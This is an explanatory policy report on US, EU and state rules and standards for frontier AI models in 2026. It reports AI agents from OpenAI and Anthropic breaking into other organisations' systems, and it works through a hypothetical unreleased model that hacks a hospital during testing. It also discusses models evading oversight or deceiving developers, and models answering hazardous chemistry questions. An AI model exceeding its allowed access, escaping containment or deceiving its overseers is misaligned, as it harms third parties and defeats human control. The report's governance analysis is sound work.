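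Unlike the general framework, AI 800-1 dealt with specific attackers and harms, which made it the closest the federal government had come to a safeguard standard for frontier models. But it was a process standard, and developers would have set their own limits on acceptable risk. NIST took comments on the second draft until March 2025, two months after Trump revoked the executive order behind it, and had not finalized the text by the end of that year.

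The AI Safety Institute also tested models. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not require anyone to publish the test results.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". He said its standards would no longer limit innovators, although the institute had only ever issued voluntary guidance. CAISI became the main point of contact for companies that want the government to test their models, and its mandate concentrated on national security. Lutnick also told it to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, assess foreign models such as China's, and resist burdensome regulation of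 American technology abroad. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and continued testing, so its daily work probably changed less than the new name suggests.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days from 2 June 2026 to set up a way to examine the strongest models before release.

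A developer finishing a model that is very good at finding software flaws, for example, may ask the government whether the model falls under the order. Officials run classified tests of the model's cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting others, decides whether to designate it a "covered frontier model". If the director does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and officials choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of organisations that might need such models.

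The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they may have it before everyone else, so the public could wait much longer than a month. Even a month is a significant delay when frontier developers release major models every few months.

The designation depends only on cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. Biden's definition had also included weapons and models that evade human control. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security, which mostly means protection against outside threats such as cyberattacks.

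Developers also have few rights under the order. Officials may share their assessments "as appropriate", so a company may never learn why its model crossed the threshold. Nobody can sue to enforce the order, and it contains no procedure for challenging a designation.

Under a clause in Trump's order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause prevents officials from using that section as the basis for a licence, but it doesn't stop them from using another law, and a separate clause preserves agencies' existing authority. When Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later, it relied on export controls, so the requirement didn't contradict the order's wording.

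The White House dropped a stronger draft of the order in May. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, reports that the draft had a much longer review window and that the final version followed months of infighting within the government. A longer window would have given testers time to look for dangers that take weeks to find, but it would also have delayed defenders' access to useful tools. The White House did not explain why 30 days was the right compromise, and the right length probably depends on the model.

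The Congressional Research Service also identified practical gaps. Trump provided no new money. The Treasury had to lead a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws but had not specifically requested funds for it in its next budget. A major developer could decline to take part, and officials might draw the threshold so narrowly that it missed dangerous models. The government would also collect sensitive details about frontier models in its own computer systems, making those systems attractive targets for spies.

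In a separate memorandum signed on 5 June, Trump told the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA, one of these agencies, therefore decides which models are dangerous while also wanting to use them. This might make it a well-informed tester, but it might also make it reluctant to annoy a supplier, or tempt it to keep a strong model from others for longer than safety requires.

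### The unpublished release framework

The voluntary framework was due by 1 August. In early July, Stan relayed a *Financial Times* report that officials were negotiating with companies over benchmarks, timelines, and who could use new models in the United States and abroad. By the end of the month, the government was reportedly close to a final version. But Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the arrangement was truly voluntary remained unclear.

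The government had still not published the framework by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models.

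The argument for calling this licensing is that officials have so much control in practice. They decide whether a model is covered, see it before other customers do, and help choose who gets it next. Developers can refuse, but they know what happened to Anthropic in June. OpenAI's chief executive reportedly told staff that month that the government was approving access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. Needing that approval is very similar to needing a licence.

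The argument against calling this review licensing is that the government cannot use it to reject a model. The order gives the government at most 30 days and sets no penalty for companies that don't take part. It also explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement, and OpenAI described its own cooperation as voluntary.

Both descriptions fit the published facts, because they differ on what happens to a developer that refuses the review. The framework would be voluntary in practice if a developer could refuse and release its model on schedule without retaliation, but the critics would be right if officials responded with an export-control letter. While the framework stays unpublished, a company can't know which response to expect, and that uncertainty gives it a reason to comply.

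The secrecy seems a bigger problem than the licensing. Under a published licensing law, applicants would at least know what they had to show and where they could appeal. Officials have a good reason to keep the cyber test questions secret, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules on who is covered, how long a review lasts or what a company can do if it disagrees.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

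On 29 September 2026, after several AI executives had called for slower development, Trump met the heads of leading technology companies at the White House. He and six of them signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, the six were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which have both published safety frameworks, are not on that list.

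Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems on their own.
2. An internal team with the power to make sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who independently assesses whether the controls work.
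4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the control teams and the auditors.

Banks have long used a similar structure, and it fills gaps in company frameworks, most of which do not promise an internal audit, for example. The outside audits and board committee also go well beyond what companies promised President Biden in 2023. The companies also covered a broader range of dangers than Executive Order 14409 does, by including biological and chemical dangers and misbehaviour by the models themselves.

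The main weakness is that the auditor has to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A virology filter designed to catch half of all dangerous questions would pass if the auditor found that it caught half. Nobody has agreed on how strong a safeguard must be or when a model is too dangerous to release. The companies also promised to resolve problems promptly but set no deadline.

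| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Joint Commitment (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Above a classified threshold for cyber ability | The signatories' frontier models |
| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that hack |
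| What developers do | Report plans, security and test results | Give the government early access | Run controls and have others check them |
| Who has to take part | Every developer above the threshold | Nobody | Six companies, by their own promise |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None for the government |

The government announced no way to enforce the commitment. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". Peer pressure worked on nuclear operators partly because every chief executive saw the grades, but under the Joint Commitment, the reports go to a company's own board. Google's leaders, for example, would learn that Meta had skipped an audit only if Meta or its auditor told them, or if something went wrong in public.

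Trump answered that a company's survival is at stake if something goes wrong. As with the chemical makers, that gives a company more reason to prevent accidents that damage its own business than to prevent harms that fall on strangers or that nobody can trace to a particular model.

Companies may still face some legal pressure to keep their commitments, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers and has sometimes treated a broken public promise as deception. But Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, which mostly pursue criminals and foreign threats. A vague promise would also be hard to enforce, for the same reasons that vague company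 frameworks are hard to audit.

### Reactions and later steps

The signatories presented the commitment as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that it wasn't "the only thing we will ever do", and Huang said innovation and safety did not conflict. Amodei, who had called for slower development that month, was more reserved and said that ways of dealing with the risks were still under discussion.

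Outside commentators disagreed mostly over whether companies can regulate themselves. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the commitment in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but said it left questions unanswered. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions.

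Events that day gave Pascal's side some support. *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. The promised internal team and board committee are meant to prevent such failures by bringing concerns to people above the managers who dismissed them. They would help only if the directors were willing to delay a profitable model. Duball notes that OpenAI also faces a class action over the hack. A large damages award might change its behaviour more than a moral obligation would.

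The document left open the possibility that the promises would later become law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving them legal force. But Duball describes the document as a stopgap for legislation that Trump still opposed and on which Congress was deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who helped announce the commitment, said that consensus was elusive and that technological progress had made the recommendations in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. The Congressional Research Service does mention a bill that would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft on transparency and security testing for frontier models.

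In early October, Trump gave the White House's AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Clayton also leads a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which had issued guidance on corporate compliance by early December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Because Clayton holds these roles and the NSA already decides which models count as covered, the security agencies now have the leading role in federal AI policy. They know a lot about cyberattacks and can handle secrets, but have less experience writing rules that the public can read and companies can contest.

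Anthropic took the clearest step of any of the companies when it gave METR's evaluators access in October. But Amodei had promised this before the White House meeting, so the commitment probably did little to bring it about.

### New names and new tests at NIST

The task force's name comes from another document that Trump signed on 29 September. In it, he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI (summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

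The change makes federal documents harder to read. AI companies use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. As Giella explains, the order gives the term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. A program that recommends films is therefore Super Intelligence in federal usage. The rules still cover the same systems, but a reader could easily mistake guidance on ordinary software for guidance on the most dangerous models. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the old term, so federal guidance and Californian rules now use different words for the same systems.

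Under its new name, the centre has continued its measurement work. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on topics such as how to make a particular molecule, where the same procedure could produce something useful or harmful. Experts wrote the questions, and Scale keeps them private so that developers can't train models on them.

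Scale tried the test on about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' safeguards performed worse than their chemistry skills, as models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

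A performance standard for safeguards needs a private, repeatable test of this kind. DualChem can't supply the whole standard, because a correct answer on paper doesn't show that a novice could carry out the procedure in a laboratory, and nobody has said what score would be too high. Scale's independence is also in question, because Meta, whose models such tests would examine, bought 49% of the company in 2025. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says the government must analyse the results and make the decisions itself, which is the right division of labour if the government has enough experts.

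The centre addressed how much models help novices in NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November. Several companies base their capability thresholds on uplift, the extra help a model gives someone, but they measure it in different ways. An agreed method would let outsiders compare companies' results, even if the companies still disagreed about how much uplift is too much. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

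NIST is also working on how to respond to AI incidents, which include attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or a model's unintended actions. In May, more than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended a workshop on the subject. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November. NIST plans to update its general guide to handling cyber incidents and may write new material for model developers. It also wants to clarify who is responsible for what when one company builds a model, another puts it into a product and a third uses it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the two companies had to respond without any such guidance.

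## Laws that rely on standards in the European Union and the American states

Nearly everything the US federal government asks of frontier developers is voluntary. The European Union and three American states require some of the same practices, but their legislators left most of the technical detail to others.

Suppose a law requires developers to reduce the risk that their models help someone make a biological weapon, and one developer relies on a virology filter. Under the EU's method, a standards committee sets how strong the filter must be and how to test it. A developer that follows the standard gets a presumption of compliance, so regulators must treat the filter as good enough unless they can show that it isn't. This method works only if the committee writes a good standard. Under California's method, the developer publishes a framework that describes its own test and explains how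 it uses recognised standards. It must then follow that framework, so the method works only if the developer commits to something worth enforcing.

### How a European standard gets legal force

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for general-purpose models. The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations has systemic risk. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify how good the tests or the protection must be.

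Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard, and their members draft and approve it. According to its *General FAQ* on AI standards, the Commission then checks whether the text accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Developers get the presumption only after the standard is listed.

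There is no harmonised standard for frontier models. The Commission had not requested one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The Commission instead points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025 and presents as a comparable way to show compliance.

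The comparison slightly overstates the Code's legal effect. According to the briefing, only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity, and the Code's introduction states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that follows the Code uses a method that the Commission considers adequate, so it can expect less paperwork and fewer arguments. But if the Commission accused it of breaking the Act, the company would probably have to defend its safeguards on their merits.

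### Why the European standards are late

The standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act deal with high-risk systems. In May 2023 the Commission gave their joint AI committee, JTC 21, until April 2025 to finish. The committee missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In *What happened*, Adam Leon Smith attributes the delays to complex standards, a tight timetable and the standards organisations' limited resources. He adds that JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse committees in European standardisation, so agreement takes a long time, and that some of the Act's requirements have no counterpart in existing international work that the committee could copy.

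In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to speed up work on the standards. A small group of experts already on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public consultation, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote. They hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. In October 2026 they published one, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, while the rest were still in development.

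People accept a consensus standard partly because anyone affected could object and get an answer before publication. Skipping the formal vote weakens that reason, because CEN and CENELEC then leave the consultation comments for the next edition. A consumer group could point out a serious mistake and still see it published. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

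Legislators also changed the law because the standards were late. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, when companies would have had to comply without standards that explained how. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Council, which represents the member states, gave the law its final approval, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (29 June 2026).

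The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Legislators did not postpone them, probably because the Code already existed. Independent experts wrote it in about ten months, while JTC 21 needed more than three years to produce its first standard under the Commission's request. The experts were faster partly because they consulted hundreds of organisations but didn't need their agreement. Giving up that agreement for speed seems worthwhile when the technology changes every few months, as long as someone can correct the experts' mistakes.

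### The steps in the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers severe risks in its chapter on safety and security, and its other chapters cover transparency and copyright. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide models with systemic risk. Its ten commitments follow the risk management cycle fairly closely.

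A signatory training a model that may turn out to be good at virology first needs a safety framework that describes its risk tiers, the safeguards required at each tier, and when the company expects to reach the next tier. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. The company must give an unredacted copy of the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving it.

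During training, the company runs quick tests at points it set in advance, for example each time it has used a certain amount of computing power. Before release, it does a full risk assessment. It must always consider four dangers (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and look for others. It then writes scenarios for each danger, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

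Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin. If the risk is too high, the company must not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. This is a firmer promise to stop than most companies had made in their own frameworks, but the company still sets the limit. If it decided to accept a 1 in 100 chance per year of causing a deadly epidemic, it would have to justify that to the AI Office, but the risk would not exceed any numerical limit in the Code.

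A company normally gives the AI Office a report on a model by the time the model is released. In it, the company has to explain why the risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation wrong. It also has to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which would help an official notice that a test was too easy. If the model is among the company's most capable, the company updates the report at least every six months unless little has changed or a stronger model is about to replace it.

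The Code also requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days or retaliate against them for publishing. It doesn't have to give this access if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment.

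If something goes wrong, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| What the model contributed to | Time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious injury, or serious damage to property or the environment | 15 days |

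A company gets longer to report a death than a breach, probably because an attack on a power grid or a computer network can still spread, and officials may be able to limit it.

The public learns much less than the AI Office does. Companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An outside researcher who doubts a company's conclusion may therefore have little information to check it against.

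### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Many of the others are small or specialised companies that don't build frontier models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer is on the list.

Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it could hold back AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The Act still binds Meta, so it has to design its own way to show compliance. Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time, and the AI Office has to invite them to sign again when it updates the text, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code.

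CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the safety chapter might shape what people expect of frontier developers worldwide. One practical reason to think so is that a company selling the same model in the EU and California would rather write one framework than two. METR's 2025 example framework already combined the Code's requirements with California's.

### What "state of the art" requires

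Signatories of the Code promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, and tests and risk estimates that are at least state of the art. The Code's glossary defines best practice as the method that providers of these models accept as the best at the time. It defines state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A company may use a less advanced method only if that method conclusively rules out systemic risk.

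If every developer tests its models' virology knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a university then publishes a much better test in which novices work in a real laboratory, a developer that keeps using the old test may fall short of the Code. This gives the Code an advantage over a harmonised standard, which would keep recommending the old questions until a committee agreed on a revision.

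But the developer can't look up whether the new test counts as state of the art. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code settles what qualifies. The memo recommends a continuing process that involves the wider community of experts, which seems better than the obvious alternatives. Companies deciding among themselves could agree that a cheap test was good enough. If the AI Office decided only after an accident, developers would learn the rule too late to follow it, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

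Even the best available method can be poor, as it is for estimating the likelihood of an AI-assisted biological attack. The safety margin is meant to cover the resulting errors, but the Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be.

### The Commission's powers and its first inquiries

For the first year that the rules for general-purpose models applied, the Commission could not penalise companies for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

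The Commission's first big test is the series of break-ins from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models got into the systems of several other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this in October. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had described the first requests to providers of the most advanced models without naming them. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

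On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The European process is much slower than the June shutdown in the United States, where Anthropic lost the right to serve foreign users within days of a reported jailbreak. Five months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission had not opened a case, which would have been far too slow if the agents had still been loose. But OpenAI and Anthropic know which law they may have broken, can respond before any penalty, and can challenge a fine in court. Their customers also kept access to their tools in the meantime.

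### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Before California enacted its current law, its legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm, to be able to shut a model down completely, and to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that its requirements did not depend on whether a model would be used in a risky setting.

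Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would design and disclose their own safety practices and others would check the companies' claims.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept SB 1047's written safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the duty of care, the shutdown requirement, the yearly audit and the ban on releasing dangerous models. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators also weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them, trading away provisions on safety and liability.

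Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and its plans for responding to incidents. It must also cover catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, as Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) explains. The developer must review the framework every year. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into commitments that the public can check and the state can enforce.

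The law requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, but doesn't require it to follow any particular one. A developer could probably comply by describing a very limited use of them. The advantage is that when someone writes a good standard for testing virology filters, for example, developers will have to address it in their frameworks without any change to the law.

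A developer can also change its promises. If it finds that running a test every six months is too expensive, it can drop the test from its framework and publish the change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Publishing the change can embarrass the company, but the state could not force it to restore the test.

### How the three state laws compare

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The main points about California's law come from FPF's *California’s SB 53*, those about New York's from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those about Illinois's from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

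| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; the framework duty applies only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers |
| Framework duty | Publish a framework, follow it and review it every year | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework |
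| Incident reports and fines | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; up to $1 million per violation | Report within 72 hours; up to $1 million for a first violation | Report safety incidents |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |

A company that operates in all three states will probably adopt the shortest deadline, so New York's 72 hours may become the usual practice nationwide. Other states may pass similar laws. CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks and follow them.

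The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The main objection is that publishing a promise doesn't show that the developer keeps it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance, so its Attorney General has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and suspicion.

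Illinois has gone furthest to meet this objection by requiring audits. California has also started to build a supply of independent assessors and auditors. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors with rules on their independence.

The fines are small for companies of this size. The European Commission could fine a developer with $10 billion in yearly turnover up to $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. Delaying a model's release by a few weeks could easily cost such a company more than $1 million, so in California the developer may worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the fine.

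### Carnegie's study of SB 53

The fullest study of how to carry out SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that came out on 10 November 2026. It describes the law as a response to a dilemma about evidence. If legislators act before they understand a risk, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 lets them collect evidence about the dangers and about companies' practices while they decide what else to require.

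Singer and colleagues think California's early decisions will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. Officials have to decide which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports. Each choice involves a trade-off. For instance, a broad reporting rule would bring in more early warnings, but a small office could miss the important ones among hundreds of trivial reports.

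They conclude that SB 53 is a critical first step, but that California still needs more and better organisations to evaluate models, a way to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and an answer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces its successors.

The study is a guide to implementation and doesn't measure whether SB 53 has made any model safer, which would have been hard to tell because the law had been in force for only ten months. The contributors know the subject well, but several have changed jobs since they did the work, and some now work for organisations that the law affects. One writer is now at Anthropic, and another is at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, an adviser to the study, is at OpenAI.

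### A model that does harm before release

Most of these rules focus on a model's release, but a model can do damage before then. Suppose a developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model with its safeguards off. A wrong setting connects the test to the internet, and the model breaks into a hospital's network. The hospital cancels operations for a week and spends $20 million on repairs, but no patient is injured.

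In the EU, the developer would first argue that the AI Act doesn't apply yet. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Tests in real-world conditions don't qualify for the exemption, but the developer never meant to test anything on a real hospital. OpenAI and Anthropic could make the same argument about the summer's break-ins, and some lawyers think it would succeed. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could answer that the incidents show a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

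The Code gives the Commission some support. Samwald and colleagues, citing the Act's preamble, wrote that providers should manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. If the developer had signed the Code, it would also have promised to report the breach within five days. But the Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, and a broken promise under the Code is only evidence that they broke the Act. If a court decided that the Act didn't cover the test, the promise would have little legal force.

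The developer's defence weakens once it wants to sell the model in the EU, because the Act then clearly applies and the developer has to explain to the AI Office why the risk is acceptable. The developer would struggle to do that convincingly without discussing the hospital. But it might not try to sell the model until months after the attack, or might never do so if it kept the model for its own research.

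California's law has the opposite weakness. It plainly covers the period before release, because the framework must address internal use, and large developers regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from it. But the developer would probably not have to report the attack on the hospital. Under SB 53, an incident is a critical safety incident only if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, if a loss of control or theft of the model's weights has injured or killed someone, or if the model has deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The hospital's $20 million in damage is only 2% of the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. If the attack had injured a single patient, the developer would have had 15 days to report it.

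The Attorney General could still sue if the developer had broken its own framework. The case would be easy if the developer had promised to disconnect every test machine from the internet, but harder if it had promised only "appropriate isolation", because its lawyers could argue that one wrong setting doesn't make the isolation inappropriate. New York's and Illinois's laws would not have applied to the real break-ins of 2026, because neither was in force.

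The EU requires more than California does but may not be able to enforce its requirements before a model is released, whereas California can enforce its limited requirements before release. A good standard for isolating dangerous tests would help with both problems. The Commission could treat it as the state of the art, and developers covered by California's law would have to explain how they use it. The standard could, for example, require a second person to confirm that a test has no route to the internet, which takes little effort and is easy to audit.

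*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, presents recommendations from Newsom's advisers for changing the law. Officials would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training and development and after release. Companies would have to report more incidents and prepare verified ways to shut a model down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to build its own successors.

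These proposals would bring back much of what Newsom vetoed in 2024, and they would cover the hospital case far better than SB 53 does. They would also give California an emergency power like the one Commerce improvised in June, so legislators would need to set its conditions in advance. They are not yet law, and Congress could still override state rules on frontier AI.

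## Standards bodies, the United Kingdom and China

A standard for isolating dangerous tests would help regulators in both Brussels and California, but no one has written it yet. Formal standards bodies work by consensus, which is slow. In the meantime, governments, companies and research groups have written documents that are quicker to produce but have less authority.

### How a consensus standard is made

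ISO and the IEC develop AI standards through a joint committee known as SC 42. Its members are national bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, and each country has one vote. A new standard goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Countries vote on whether to start, and several must promise to send experts | About 3 months |
| Drafting | The experts write a working draft | 6 to 12 months |
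| Committee comments | Countries send in objections and the experts revise the draft, sometimes more than once | 2 to 4 months a round |
| Main ballot | Countries consult people at home, then vote and comment | 3 months, plus time to deal with the comments |
| Final ballot | Countries vote yes or no on the finished text; the committee can skip this if the main ballot went smoothly | 2 months |
| Publication | Editors prepare the text | 1 to 2 months |
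| Review | Countries decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw the standard | At least every 5 years |

The process usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. A frontier developer that releases a major model every 110 days would release about ten in that time.

Employers, rather than standards bodies, generally pay the experts, so a large company can send several people to every meeting while a consumer group may struggle to send one. Universities, consultancies and government agencies also take part.

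Suppose a draft standard requires a second person to confirm that the computer running a dangerous test has no route to the internet. One developer comments that it can't test a web-browsing agent this way. The committee has to consider the comment, and might decide to permit connections that the second person approved in advance, which is a better rule. But if another company complains about the cost, the committee might settle on "appropriate isolation", which everyone can accept because it requires almost nothing definite.

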